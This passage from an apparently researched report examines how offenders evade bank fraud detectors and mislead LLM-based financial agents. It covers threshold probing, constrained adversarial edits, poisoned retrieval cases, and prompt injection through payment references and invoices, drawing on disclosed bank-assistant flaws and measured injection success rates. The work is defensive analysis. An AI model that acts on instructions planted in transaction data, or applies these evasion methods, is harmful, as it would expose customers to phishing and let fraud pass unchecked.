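An attack on a bank's past cases would be harder, because a fraudster has to get a real fraud past the bank to create each false case, whereas Zou and colleagues could write any text they wanted. FinFRE-RAG, for example, retrieves 20 similar transactions, so at least 11 would have to be false cases for these to form a majority on their own. Fewer might be enough, because some of the other transactions would be honest customers' payments, which also count as legitimate cases. Nobody appears to have measured this for fraud. A bank could reduce the risk by retrieving only cases that an investigator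 has confirmed, or by waiting to use cases until most complaints would have arrived, but it would then have fewer and older examples.

### Weaknesses that language models might add

Many banks could end up using the same few language models. FIS, for example, runs its investigation agent on Anthropic's Claude, which other customers can also pay to use. An offender could therefore test methods on the same underlying model without stealing a bank's dataset or risking an account. A method that worked at one bank might also work at others that use the same model.

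This is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. The offender would have the model but not the bank's instructions, past cases, customer histories or threshold. Those matter a great deal, since Ahn and colleagues found that rewording one instruction changed an agent's F1 score by ten percentage points. In Carminati and colleagues' experiment, only an exact copy of the detector gave the attacker certainty. But their attacker also did well with a surrogate that used different data and columns, so a partial copy can be useful. Researchers could settle the question by preparing frauds on the public model and measuring how many get past several banks' complete systems.

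Explanations could be a more immediate problem. In the example with a single hidden limit, an offender needs about ten answers to find the limit. If a language model explains that a payment was above the limit of 6,200, the offender needs only one. Even a vague explanation, such as too many payments in one day, reveals what to change. A conventional system usually returns a fixed, bank-approved message, but a customer-service model writes its own, and its prompt may contain the internal policy.

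The size of this risk is also unknown. *FraudBench* includes attempts to extract private data, but its overall scores don't show how often a refusal reveals a detection rule. The model's explanation could also mislead the offender, since AlMarri and colleagues found that models often describe their own reasons incorrectly. But if the model quoted a written rule, it would still reveal that rule.

### What it costs to make probing harder

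A bank can make its answers less informative by varying the threshold at random. Suppose it replaces a fixed limit of 5,000 with one drawn at random between 4,000 and 6,000 for each payment. A payment of 5,000 then goes through half the time, so the offender can no longer tell from a single answer which half of the range to search. But the offender can still test repeatedly to estimate the odds, or stay below 4,000.

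With the random limit, the bank declines a quarter of honest customers' payments of 4,500, which the fixed limit always allowed. It also lets through a quarter of fraudulent payments of 5,500, which the fixed limit would always have stopped. A better version gives each account its own secret limit and keeps it for some months. An offender could still find the limit on one account, but it would be of little use on the next.

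Limiting the number of attempts can help if the attacker learns slowly. When the attacker in *FRAUD-RLA* controlled every column, 15% of the first 300 frauds got past the Random Forest, compared with 75% across 4,000. A bank that stopped the attack at 300 would have prevented most of the learning. The same limit would have done little for the neural network with hidden history, which accepted 80% of the first 300. Banks therefore have a reason to choose a detector that resists probing before they rely on limits.

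A strict limit also catches people who are travelling, moving house or running a market stall. In the earlier example with 999,000 honest payments and a 1% false-positive rate, a bank that froze an account after one refusal could freeze up to 9,990 honest accounts. Waiting for a second refusal would spare many of these customers, but not all, because whatever made the first payment look unusual may also apply to the next. Linking accounts can similarly catch honest customers when relatives share a device or an address.

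Limits on attempts also don't account for similarities between the attempts. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) proposes a fast, separate model that scores a user's whole interaction with an agent before the agent takes a sensitive action. Such a model might detect a series of requests that differ only slightly, even if each one looks harmless.

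Another defence is to train the detector on simulated frauds before a real attack. Paladini and colleagues altered legitimate transfers in ways an attacker might, then added those the detector missed to the training data as fraud. When the attacker had limited knowledge, this cut thefts by at least 97% with the XGBoost detector, and to zero in most tests. With the active-learning detector, however, thefts rose by 32% in one test. The defence also increased false positives by 13 to 83%, and the detectors had already been flagging 4 to 9% of legitimate transfers. An 83% increase means that a detector that wrongly flagged 5 in every 100 legitimate transfers would flag about 9.

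Withholding the reason for a refusal does not make a detector less accurate, but it only slows probing, because the bank cannot hide whether a payment went through. It also leaves honest customers unable to correct a wrong address or explain an unusual purchase. A bank could send everyone the same short message and let customers discuss the details with a trained employee after proving who they are. That would protect the detection rule from automated probing, but a launderer who owns the account would still pass the identity check.

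## Changing the details of a transaction to lower its risk score

An offender who can test payments on a surrogate model still has to decide which details to change. Researchers treat this as a search problem, but their estimates of how often the search succeeds vary greatly, partly because they make different assumptions about what an offender can change.

### The attacker's problem

Let x be the original payment, x′ the changed one, f the detector's score and T the score at which the bank intervenes. The attacker looks for an x′ that meets four conditions:

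1. f(x′) < T, so the detector passes the changed payment.
2. d(x, x′) ≤ B, where d measures the size of the change and B is the attacker's budget.
3. G(x′) = 1, where G is a check that returns 1 for a valid financial record and 0 for an invalid one.
4. x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every field i that the attacker does not control. A field that the bank computes, such as a ratio, may change only as its formula requires.

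In an invented example, a thief has taken over a bank account and wants to send €1,900 at 3 a.m. The customer's average payment is €80, and the detector also uses the ratio of the amount to this average. The bank stops any payment with a risk score of 60 or more. The thief is willing to wait up to a day and to send as little as €600.

| Payment | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| €1,900 at 3 a.m. | 81 | The bank stops it |
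| The same, but with an average of €400 | 47 | The thief cannot edit the average |
| The same, but with a ratio of 5 | 45 | Invalid, because 1,900 / 80 is 23.75 |
| €80 at 2 p.m. | 12 | Outside the budget |
| €700 at 2 p.m., with a ratio of 8.75 | 55 | Meets all four conditions |

A program that searched only for low scores would count the edited average and the false ratio as successes, even though no thief could produce either one.

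### How the rules of a test change its result

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much these conditions matter. It is unrelated to Pai and Xian's customer-service test of the same name. The 2026 paper uses four public datasets: European card payments from 2013 (CCFD), IEEE-CIS online payments, simulated card payments from the Sparkov generator, and about 1.3 million loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. The Lending Club task is to predict which borrowers will default, so it concerns credit risk, not fraud.

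The three models are a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the scores of these two and a logistic regression. The main attack, CAPGD, has full access to the neural network. It calculates how a small change in each column would affect the network's error, changes the values to increase that error, and repeats this ten times. No numerical value may change by more than a tenth of its column's standard deviation.

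Zeng and colleagues ran the attack under three protocols:

1. The attack ignores the rules for valid records.
2. The attack ignores the rules, and a program then discards the invalid records.
3. A program repairs the record after every step of the attack. A stricter version also freezes the fields that the attacker does not control.

For a Lending Club loan, the repair recalculates the monthly instalment from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

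instalment = L × r × (1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about $332. If the attack lowers the loan to $9,500 but leaves the instalment at $332, the record is invalid. The repair changes the instalment to $316, and the attack continues from the corrected record.

The table shows how many of the neural network's predictions the attack changed while keeping the record valid, averaged over three runs. CCFD has no results for the third protocol because its columns are anonymised, so the researchers had no rules to enforce.

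| Dataset | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Records repaired during the attack | Repaired, with the attacker's fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An attack on the Lending Club model that followed the rules for valid loan records changed 2,832 predictions, about a tenth of the loans in the test set. Without those rules, the same attack kept producing impossible loans, and only about four successful attacks remained after the invalid records were discarded. A lender that ran only the second test might conclude that the model was safe, but the test is little evidence of whether the model can resist attacks that use possible loans.

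The attack did better on Lending Club when it could change fewer fields. With repairs alone, it changed about 2,830 predictions, but only 2,071 of those records were valid, because the program repaired the instalment but did not enforce every other rule, such as that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total. Freezing the credit-bureau fields probably stopped the attack from breaking such rules. It also hardly weakened the attack, since the model relied heavily on fields that borrowers fill in themselves, such as income, loan amount and purpose.

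On IEEE-CIS, freezing fields had the opposite effect and cut successes from 93.7 to 4.3. The model relied mostly on columns that Zeng and colleagues assumed a fraudster could not change, such as the payment company's internal risk features. Its PR-AUC was 0.433 without an attack, 0.079 with repairs alone and 0.412 when the attack could change only the fields assumed to be under the fraudster's control. But the researchers call their list of changeable fields conservative, and a patient fraudster can influence some of the frozen ones through account nurturing.

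The test also prevented attacks from changing a category, such as the card type. The software represents each category as a set of columns, with a 1 for the true type and a 0 for the others. With a budget of 0.1, an attack can lower the 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1, so the repair always restores the original type. A real thief might well have several types of card and be able to switch between them.

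### What the 2,832 changed predictions mean

The count includes every changed prediction, so it can include good borrowers whom the model newly rejects. The attack seems to have raised good borrowers' risk scores as well as lowering defaulters' scores, although no applicant would want to look riskier. PR-AUC on Lending Club fell to 0.105, whereas a random ranking would get about 0.20 and the worst possible ranking about 0.107 by the average-precision formula. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many defaulters the model newly approved.

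The figure also applies only to the neural network. CAPGD needs gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each column affects the error, and XGBoost does not provide them because its score moves in jumps. Instead, the researchers attacked XGBoost with Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. On Lending Club, Square Attack changed 290 of XGBoost's predictions and 2,797 of the neural network's. They ran it only under the first two protocols, so these results don't show how XGBoost would do against an attack with the rules built in.

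XGBoost's apparent strength may also depend on the attack. On CCFD, its PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which searches along the boundary between the "fraudulent" and "legitimate" classifications. Both figures are imprecise because each CCFD test set contains only about ten frauds, but the gap between them is large enough to take seriously.

Whether a test counts invalid records can change which model a bank would choose. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network did best under Square Attack when invalid records counted, with a PR-AUC of 0.109 compared with XGBoost's 0.037. After the researchers discarded invalid records, XGBoost did best, with 0.548 compared with 0.432. The second ranking mainly shows which model works better on ordinary payments, because discarding invalid records removes most of the attack.

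### Adding ordinary purchases

An offender can also keep the suspicious payment as it is and change the payment history around it. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, attacked models that process a customer's payments in order. The attacker cannot edit past payments but can add a few new ones. A program starts with random purchases, uses a surrogate model (a stand-in for the target) to find the types of merchant that would change the prediction most, and replaces the random purchases with purchases from those types.

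The models predicted a customer's age group, whether the customer would leave the bank, or whether they would default on a loan. None of them was a fraud detection model. The table shows the share of predictions that changed when the surrogate had the same design as the target and when it had a different one.

| Prediction | Payments added | Same design | Different design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 4 | 53% | 70% |
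| Age group, second dataset | 4 | 81% | 20% |
| Leaving the bank | 4 | 54% | 57% |
| Loan default | 6 | 56% | 36% |

Adding a few payments can change a model's prediction even for a customer with a long history. In the loan data, the average customer had 268 payments, and adding six more changed over half the predictions. The added payments can also be cheap, because their amount made little difference to the attack's success.

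The attack was weaker on two of the four tasks when the surrogate and target models had different designs. The target model changed as well as the surrogate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a poor surrogate. Fursov and colleagues suggest that the attack still works across designs because models that read payments in order give extra weight to the last few payments.

A card thief would need to make the harmless purchases before the fraud, as in account nurturing, but a launderer could also add them afterwards, before the bank reviews the account.

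Fursov and colleagues also trained a separate model to recognise histories with added payments. It was 97 to 100% accurate, partly because the most effective attack kept adding payments to the same few types of merchant. But half of the test histories had added payments, and the model's precision would be far lower at a bank where few do. An attacker who knew about the second model could also search for purchases that get past both models.

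### Whether the same changes fool another model

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) altered frauds in the European card dataset to mislead a logistic regression, whose recall fell from 92% to 56%. A Random Forest then missed 34 of the 36 altered frauds that had fooled the regression. This suggests that a bank cannot rely on being protected by using a different kind of model from the one the attacker practised on.

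The experiment allowed changes that might be impossible in real life. It shifted every column by 2.2 in the column's own units. For one fraud, this lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53, which any thief could do. But it also shifted 28 anonymised columns, often by more than their original value, and a thief cannot set those columns directly. Fok and colleagues also did not try random shifts of the same size, which might have confused the Random Forest too. Carminati and colleagues' rehearsed bank transfers are better evidence that attacks carry over, because they used only changes a real attacker could make.

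### Training on attacked records

Adversarial training adds records altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. Paladini and colleagues used a version of this method. In *FraudBench*, adversarial training was the best defence for the neural network. The table shows PR-AUC when the attack made only valid changes to the attacker's own fields.

| Dataset | No attack or defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
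|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Clipping replaces any value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. It was unlikely to stop this attack, which moved each number by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and so left most of them well inside the limit. Clipping can also discard useful information, because an extreme amount may be a sign of fraud. Neither defence helped on CCFD.

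After adversarial training, the Lending Club model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did without an attack. The training may have taught the model to rely less on fields that borrowers can change, or the ten-step attack may have been too weak against the retrained model. Zeng and colleagues leave two stronger attacks to future work.

Adversarial training tends to protect against attacks similar to those used in training. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on Lending Club data and let the attacks change only what an applicant could change. Training against one gradient-based attack also helped against others of that type, but gave only weak protection against random corruption of the data. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced protection without reducing accuracy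 on ordinary applications.

### Relying on details that are costly to fake

Money and time limit what a fraudster can change. *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SR-Fraud's, reports that a six-month-old payment account costs about $42 on the black market and a new one about $21. A detector that uses account age therefore makes a fraudster pay more for an older account or wait for a new one to age.

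Their system, GAMER, sometimes ignores columns that are cheap to fake. Suppose faking column i costs C, and brings the fraudster an extra profit of U if the detector uses that column. If the detector uses it with probability p, the fraudster expects to gain p × U. The best p makes this gain equal to the cost:

p = min(1, C / U)

If faking a column costs a fraudster $4 and brings in $10 when the detector uses that column, the detector should use it 40% of the time. The fraudster then expects to gain $4, which only covers the cost. If faking the column costs more than it brings in, the detector can always use it.

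GAMER runs two models. One uses every column, and the other is trained on records with columns hidden at random according to these probabilities. The two usually give similar scores on ordinary payments. If the scores differ by more than they normally did in training, GAMER treats this as a sign that someone may have faked a detail and uses the second model's result. But if the first model classifies the payment as fraud, GAMER always keeps that result.

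The researchers tested GAMER on two months of transactions from a large online payment company. In January 2023, halfway through the period, attackers exploited weaknesses in the company's detector and doubled the rate of losses. Because the data include a real attack, the test is more realistic than one in which researchers invent the attack.

| Method | F1 with TabNet, a neural network | F1 with LightGBM, a tree-based model |
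|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.550 | 0.534 |
| Best form of adversarial training | 0.583 | – |
| GAMER | 0.683 | 0.666 |

GAMER's F1 score was about a quarter higher than with no defence. The paper's headline gain of 67.5% comes from a day-by-day comparison with the model that uses every column, and very low scores on some days may have inflated that figure. The labels came from customers' complaints, so the results leave out unreported fraud.

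Adversarial training did worse here than in *FraudBench*, probably because real fraudsters made larger changes. The training prepares a model for changes up to a chosen size, but a fraudster can change an amount completely. Adversarial training also made the model less accurate on ordinary payments. In a separate test on IEEE-CIS without an attack, an undefended model had an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for GAMER and at most 0.61 for adversarial training.

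GAMER depends on experts' estimates of how much it costs to fake each detail. In a simulation, errors of up to 300% in these estimates lowered its average F1 by only 6.5%, so they can be fairly rough. After the company deployed GAMER, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and daily attacks fell by 10 to 20%. But regulatory data showed that attackers had moved to other payment platforms, so some of the attacks the company avoided hit its competitors instead.

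### Whether language models are vulnerable in the same way

*FraudBench* includes no language models, and nobody appears to have published an equivalent test of a language model that scores payments. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review, found that few studies of language models in credit risk had tested robustness. A test like *FraudBench*'s should be feasible for language models, because *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) has already run them on 79,200 Lending Club loans to study their explanations.

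The closest equivalent concerns computer networks. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) tested seven language models that read descriptions of network traffic and decide whether it is an attack. An attacker can set some columns of the traffic data, such as the number of bytes sent, but not others, such as the other computer's response time. Li changed only the columns an attacker can set, tried the changes first on an XGBoost model as a stand-in, and then gave the altered data to the language models.

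Whether the language models or LightGBM were more vulnerable depended on the dataset. The attack succeeded 7.2 times as often against the language models as against LightGBM on one of the five datasets, and 1.4 times as often on another. The results were similar on two datasets, and LightGBM was more vulnerable on the last. Li did not enforce every rule for valid traffic, so some records could contain a fractional number of packets. Enforcing such rules can change a result greatly, as the Lending Club results show.

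*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) is closer to this section's subject, but the models it tests are less like language models. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers that read labelled examples alongside a new case, much as FinFRE-RAG does, but they process numbers instead of text. When an attacker had full access to the model and made only valid changes to the data, they identified only 8.5% and 10.2%, respectively, of the positive cases in Lending Club data. The most robust specialised model identified 52.6%.

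The four conditions at the start of this section also apply to language models, because they describe the payment and the offender rather than the detector. A bank testing a language model should therefore build the rules into the attack and change only what an offender can change. It should also check who controls the fields in the prompt. FinFRE-RAG chooses the ten columns that best predict fraud, and if offenders set most of them, the model may be easy to fool. The reasoning behind GAMER suggests choosing columns that are both informative and hard to fake, but nobody seems to have tried this with a language model.

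The success rates do not carry over to language models. CAPGD needs gradients, which providers of commercial models do not normally share. Small changes in a number may also affect a language model differently, because it processes numbers as pieces of text. If the model gives scores from 1 to 5, many changes may leave the score the same, while one that lowers it from 4 to 3 could release the payment. Language models may also have weaknesses that these tests do not cover. *The Power of Order* (2026), for example, concerns attacks that fool language models by rearranging a table. A bank's software normally fixes the order of the columns, but an offender can influence the order of payments in a transaction history.

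Adversarial training is also harder to use, because a bank that rents a model usually cannot retrain it on attacked records. The bank could instead include attacked records with correct labels among the past cases in the prompt. Djilani and colleagues tried a similar method on tabular models. On Lending Club data, it raised the share of positive cases correctly identified under attack from 9.9% to 41.2%, compared with 81.5% for an adversarially trained specialised model.

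## Text written to mislead the model

The attacks described so far change the numbers and categories in a transaction, or the payments around it. Offenders can also mislead a language model through the names, payment references and documents they write. A defence against one kind of misleading text may not work against another.

The best-known way to mislead a model with text is prompt injection. A launderer might plant an instruction in an invoice telling the bank's AI agent to close the case. Researchers call this form indirect because the instruction comes from data the agent retrieves rather than from its user.

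An offender can also corrupt a query by adding a character to a name. Agents often pass names to other programs, such as search engines, which may process what looks like a typo as a command. The search then returns the wrong results, and the model draws a wrong conclusion from them even though its reasoning is sound.

A launderer can also mislead the model with a false explanation, without using instructions or special characters. The launderer might send a forged contract to explain a large transfer, or write "school fees" in the reference of a payment for something else. The model still does the task the bank set, but it uses false evidence. Launderers have long told human analysts the same kinds of lies. False cases planted in a retrieval store, described earlier, mislead a model in much the same way.

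### How a payment reference reaches the prompt

The payment reference is a good example, because almost anyone can write one:

1. The sender types a short reference. For euro transfers in the SEPA system, it can have up to 140 characters from a restricted set.
2. The sender's bank passes the reference on with the amount and account details, and the recipient's bank stores it in the transaction record.
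3. Later, a customer asks the bank's assistant to list recent payments, or an alert sets off an investigation agent.
4. Software fetches the relevant records and copies them into the model's prompt, including the reference.
5. The model processes the bank's instructions, the question and the reference as one sequence of tokens.
6. The model writes an answer or calls a tool.

The weakness appears in the fifth step. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers on these attacks and defences against them. They point out that ordinary programs have separate channels for different kinds of input, whereas an agent keeps trusted instructions and untrusted data in the same memory. The bank can label the reference as data, but the label is only more text, and nothing guarantees that the model will follow it.

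A stranger who knows an account number can therefore put text into the account holder's records for one cent. The bank controls the fourth step, which determines whether that text reaches the model. A model given only selected columns, as in FinFRE-RAG, may never receive the payment reference. A customer assistant usually needs the reference, because customers want to know what a payment was for.

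### Three disclosed flaws

Unit21 sells AI agents that investigate fraud and laundering alerts. *Risk Decisions in the Era of AI* (Perelman, 2026) describes a test in which Doyensec, a security firm hired by Unit21, attacked the company's platform. The testers created a record for a well-known person and added one character to the last name. Unit21's software copied the name straight into a web search, and the search engine treated the character as a command to exclude pages containing that name. The agent reported no adverse news and summarised an unrelated person's profile instead.

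Unit21 now removes such characters before the search. Perelman, who works in marketing at Unit21, adds that Doyensec tested extensively for prompt injection and found no attack that worked from start to finish, but flagged a possible route in the design. This is the vendor's own account, and Doyensec may have missed a working attack.

The other two cases involve assistants that answer customers' questions. Blue41, a security company, tested the assistant of an unnamed European bank by sending a customer one or two cents with an instruction planted in the payment reference. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant displayed a phishing message asking them to log in again. A customer would have good reason to trust the message because it appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions.

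Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a business bank whose assistant could look up customer data and start certain actions. The bank's web page displayed the assistant's answers without neutralising any program code in them. If an attacker could get the assistant to repeat code, that code would run in the customer's logged-in session. In the demonstration, the code only fetched the user's email address.

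Positive Security delivered the code through hidden text in an invoice and through a pair of one-cent transfers. The invoice worked when the user uploaded it and asked the assistant to add the payee. Character restrictions would normally keep code out of the transfers' payment references, but the model could rebuild it from permitted characters.

The transfer demonstration is weaker evidence than the invoice because the testers repeated some of the instructions in the user's own prompt. They did this because they were using a live bank and did not want to send many suspicious payments. They showed that text from a payment reference could reach the model's answer and run as code, but not that the transfers alone would have been enough to cause this. They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank fixed it two days later.

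The Blue41 and Positive Security cases show that a payment reference can change what a model writes, but neither company attacked a fraud classifier. The bank in Positive Security's case advertises agents that continuously analyse transactions, but the testers did not attack them. A reference that changes a risk score or closes an alert is a plausible next step, but neither company has demonstrated one. None of the three disclosures gives a success rate.

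### How often planted instructions work

The largest measurement comes from a public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people tried to make AI agents do something harmful by planting text in an email, a file or a web page (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. A bank reviewer who sees only the agent's summary may therefore miss such an attack.

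Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average rate was 4.8% for agents that called tools and 2.5% for agents that wrote code. These rates cover very different tasks, from sorting email to reviewing software, so none of them measures how often attempts against a fraud-screening system would succeed.

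All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks better. When the researchers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an offender can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

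P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.005 and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. With p = 0.085, ten attempts give 59%.

The competition's other results show that the attempts were not independent. The total number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but this does not establish independence, because the average success rate can stay steady even when attempts differ greatly.

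Some tasks were much harder to attack than others. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. If the other 24 were impossible and participants spread their attempts evenly, the overall success rate of 0.5% would mean a rate of 1.4% in the 13 vulnerable scenarios (0.5% × 37/13). An attacker who made 100 attempts on one of those would have a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. For a randomly chosen scenario, the chance would be 27%, compared with 39% if all scenarios were equally vulnerable, and unlimited attempts would raise it to no more than 35%.

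Attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time, so an offender who has found a text that works is far more likely to succeed on the next attempt than on the first. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and a bank is more likely to be harmed by someone like them than by an average participant.

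Conditions at a bank also differ. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and could read the agent's reply, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. A launderer usually can't see the bank's prompt or find out whether an agent closed an alert. Each payment with a strange reference would also give the bank another chance to notice.

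The offender could avoid most of this exposure by rehearsing on a public model. In the re-run, the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An offender who doesn't know which model the bank uses would therefore do best to practise on the most resistant one available.

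The 39% is therefore a reason not to rely on a low success rate per attempt when attempts take little effort and nobody is counting them. It is not an estimate for any particular bank.

### When a fraudster keeps talking

Scammers often spread a false story over several messages. They may begin with a friendly introduction, answer some questions, and ask for money only later. *Rethinking Fraud Safety Evaluation* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models resist this approach. After each message, the model had to reject the request, ask a question or comply. One simulated scammer followed a fixed script of increasingly pressing messages, and another adapted each message to the model's last decision.

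The researchers wanted to know how early a model refuses. If T is the maximum number of rounds, their score is

early-refusal score = (1/T) × Σ (share of frauds rejected by round k), for k = 1 to T

In this test, T was 4. For each fraud, a model scores 1 if it rejects the fraud at the first message, 0.75 at the second, 0.5 at the third, 0.25 at the fourth, or 0 if it never rejects it.

Some of the models also received a summary of the network around the conversation, which included the sender, the organisation, any contact details and how often these had appeared before. A separate model for networks added a risk score. In one version, the summary also showed how the risk changed from round to round.

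| What the model received | Score, fixed script | Score, scammer who adapts | Honest conversations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.847 | 0.838 | 36% |
| With network summary | 0.950 | 0.944 | 89% |
| With summary that tracks changes | 0.978 | 0.963 | 84% |

The summaries helped the models refuse fraud sooner but also made them reject most honest conversations. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 conversations are fraudulent. At the rates Jiang and colleagues measured after the first message, a model given only the conversation would reject about 78 fraudulent conversations and 191 honest ones. A model also given the summary that tracks changes would reject 95 fraudulent conversations and 484 honest ones.

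When it tracked changes, the network model gave fraudulent conversations in a sample of test cases an average risk score of 0.80 and honest ones 0.07, so it did not cause the errors. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a very small language model, rejected 34 to 37% of honest conversations without a summary, and 87 to 89% with a summary containing the network model's correct low score. Replacing the low score with a high one raised the rate only to about 98%, so most of the extra rejections came from the mere presence of a summary that looked like a fraud report.

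The instructions probably contributed to the rejection of honest conversations, since they told the model to prefer rejection when the summary indicated fraud. Telling Qwen not to reject routine updates without direct evidence lowered the share of honest conversations it rejected from 85% to 70% in one set. Jiang and colleagues also suggest showing the summary only when the risk score is above a threshold, but did not test this. That change would leave more of the decision to the network model, and offenders would have an incentive to keep the risk score low.

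These results are early evidence about one way of presenting network information. The main test used two small models and only 20 fraudulent conversations in each of two random splits. The software built the network from the conversations, not from a bank's account records. The adaptive scammer did only slightly better than the fixed script, but it relied largely on templates, and a human scammer could be more persuasive.

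FinSec, a system for detecting risky conversations with financial agents, tries to anticipate where a conversation is heading. Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Conversations Risk Detection LLMs in Financial Agents via Multi-Stage Generative Rollout*, designed it in four stages:

1. Software compares the conversation with known warning signs of laundering, such as splitting up amounts or moving money in a circle.
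2. If the risk looks high enough, the system simulates several ways in which the conversation could continue. It takes the highest risk on each path and averages them.
3. A language model reads the conversation, along with a few labelled examples, and judges whether it is safe.
4. The system combines the three results into one risk score:

risk = α × warning signs + β × simulated future + γ × language model's judgement

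The language model has by far the largest weight, with γ = 0.75. The other two weights are between 0.10 and 0.15.

On the financial part of R-Judge, a public set of agent conversations, FinSec had an F1 of 90.1%, compared with 76.5% for OpenAI's o3 with a standard prompt. FinSec's attack success rate of 9.09% is a weighted measure of the risky conversations it missed, not the share of attacks that would have taken someone's money.

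Making a model more suspicious can lead it to flag more safe conversations. In an earlier version, Jiang and Wu added the attacker's point of view directly to o3's prompt. On conversations with unintended risks, a category separate from injection attacks, the share of safe conversations that the model correctly left alone fell from 80% to 33%. Words such as "account" and "amount" are common in honest financial conversations, and a model prompted to look for attacks can easily misread them.

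In FinSec, Jiang and Wu moved the attacker's point of view into the simulation stage to avoid this. They don't report FinSec's own false alarm rate, so a bank can't tell how well the change worked. The exact figures also need caution, because two tables swap o3's results for injection attacks and unintended risks. Several percentages, including 9.09%, are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that some results depend on very few conversations.

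### Why input filters fail on their own

One response to planted instructions is to screen text before the model reads it, usually with a small classifier that looks for text resembling an instruction. Blue41's bank already had such protections, but they missed the planted text because it looked like ordinary transaction data. The text became dangerous only when the assistant put it into a prompt and wrote an answer from it, and a filter that checks one reference at a time cannot detect that.

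Splitting a text across two payments, as Positive Security did, makes this problem worse, because each half may look harmless. A filter for instructions is also unlikely to catch the other kinds of misleading text. The altered name in Unit21's test contained no instruction to the agent, and a forged invoice can look exactly like a real one.

Filters against planted instructions do much better in ordinary tests than against an attacker who adapts. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on agents that do jobs such as banking, travel booking and shopping. They compared a fixed, hand-written attack with one that a language model rewrote up to six times. The attacking model received only the success rate of each version, with no information about which defence it faced.

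The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly vulnerable model. The first three defences are filters, and DRIFT limits what the agent may do.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A bank that tested PIGuard only with the fixed attack would conclude that it was perfect. But more than a quarter of adaptive attacks succeeded against the filter, compared with 52.4% when there was no defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, PIGuard's failure rate was zero against the fixed attack and only 4.6% against the adaptive one.

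A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also more honest text. PIGuard and ProtectAI already reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half, because they removed information the agents needed. Payment references are especially difficult to filter because honest customers use them to give instructions about the payment, such as "Please credit to invoice 214, not 213". If a filter flagged 1% of honest references at the bank in the earlier example, which had a million payments, it would produce nearly 10,000 false alarms, about as many as the fraud detector.

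Filters also did worse when users left more decisions to the agent. Ma and colleagues compared fully specified requests, such as changing an address to a given one, with open-ended requests, such as doing everything on a to-do list. With PIGuard in place, the adaptive attack succeeded on 17% of the fully specified requests and 54% of the open-ended ones. Investigating an alert resembles an open-ended request because the agent chooses its own next steps.

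### Limiting what the text can do

A bank can avoid some attacks by giving the model less free text. Blue41 recommends leaving out any field that a task doesn't require. For example, an agent that checks how often an account makes payments doesn't need the payment references. But a reference that contradicts the rest of the record may be the best clue in the case.

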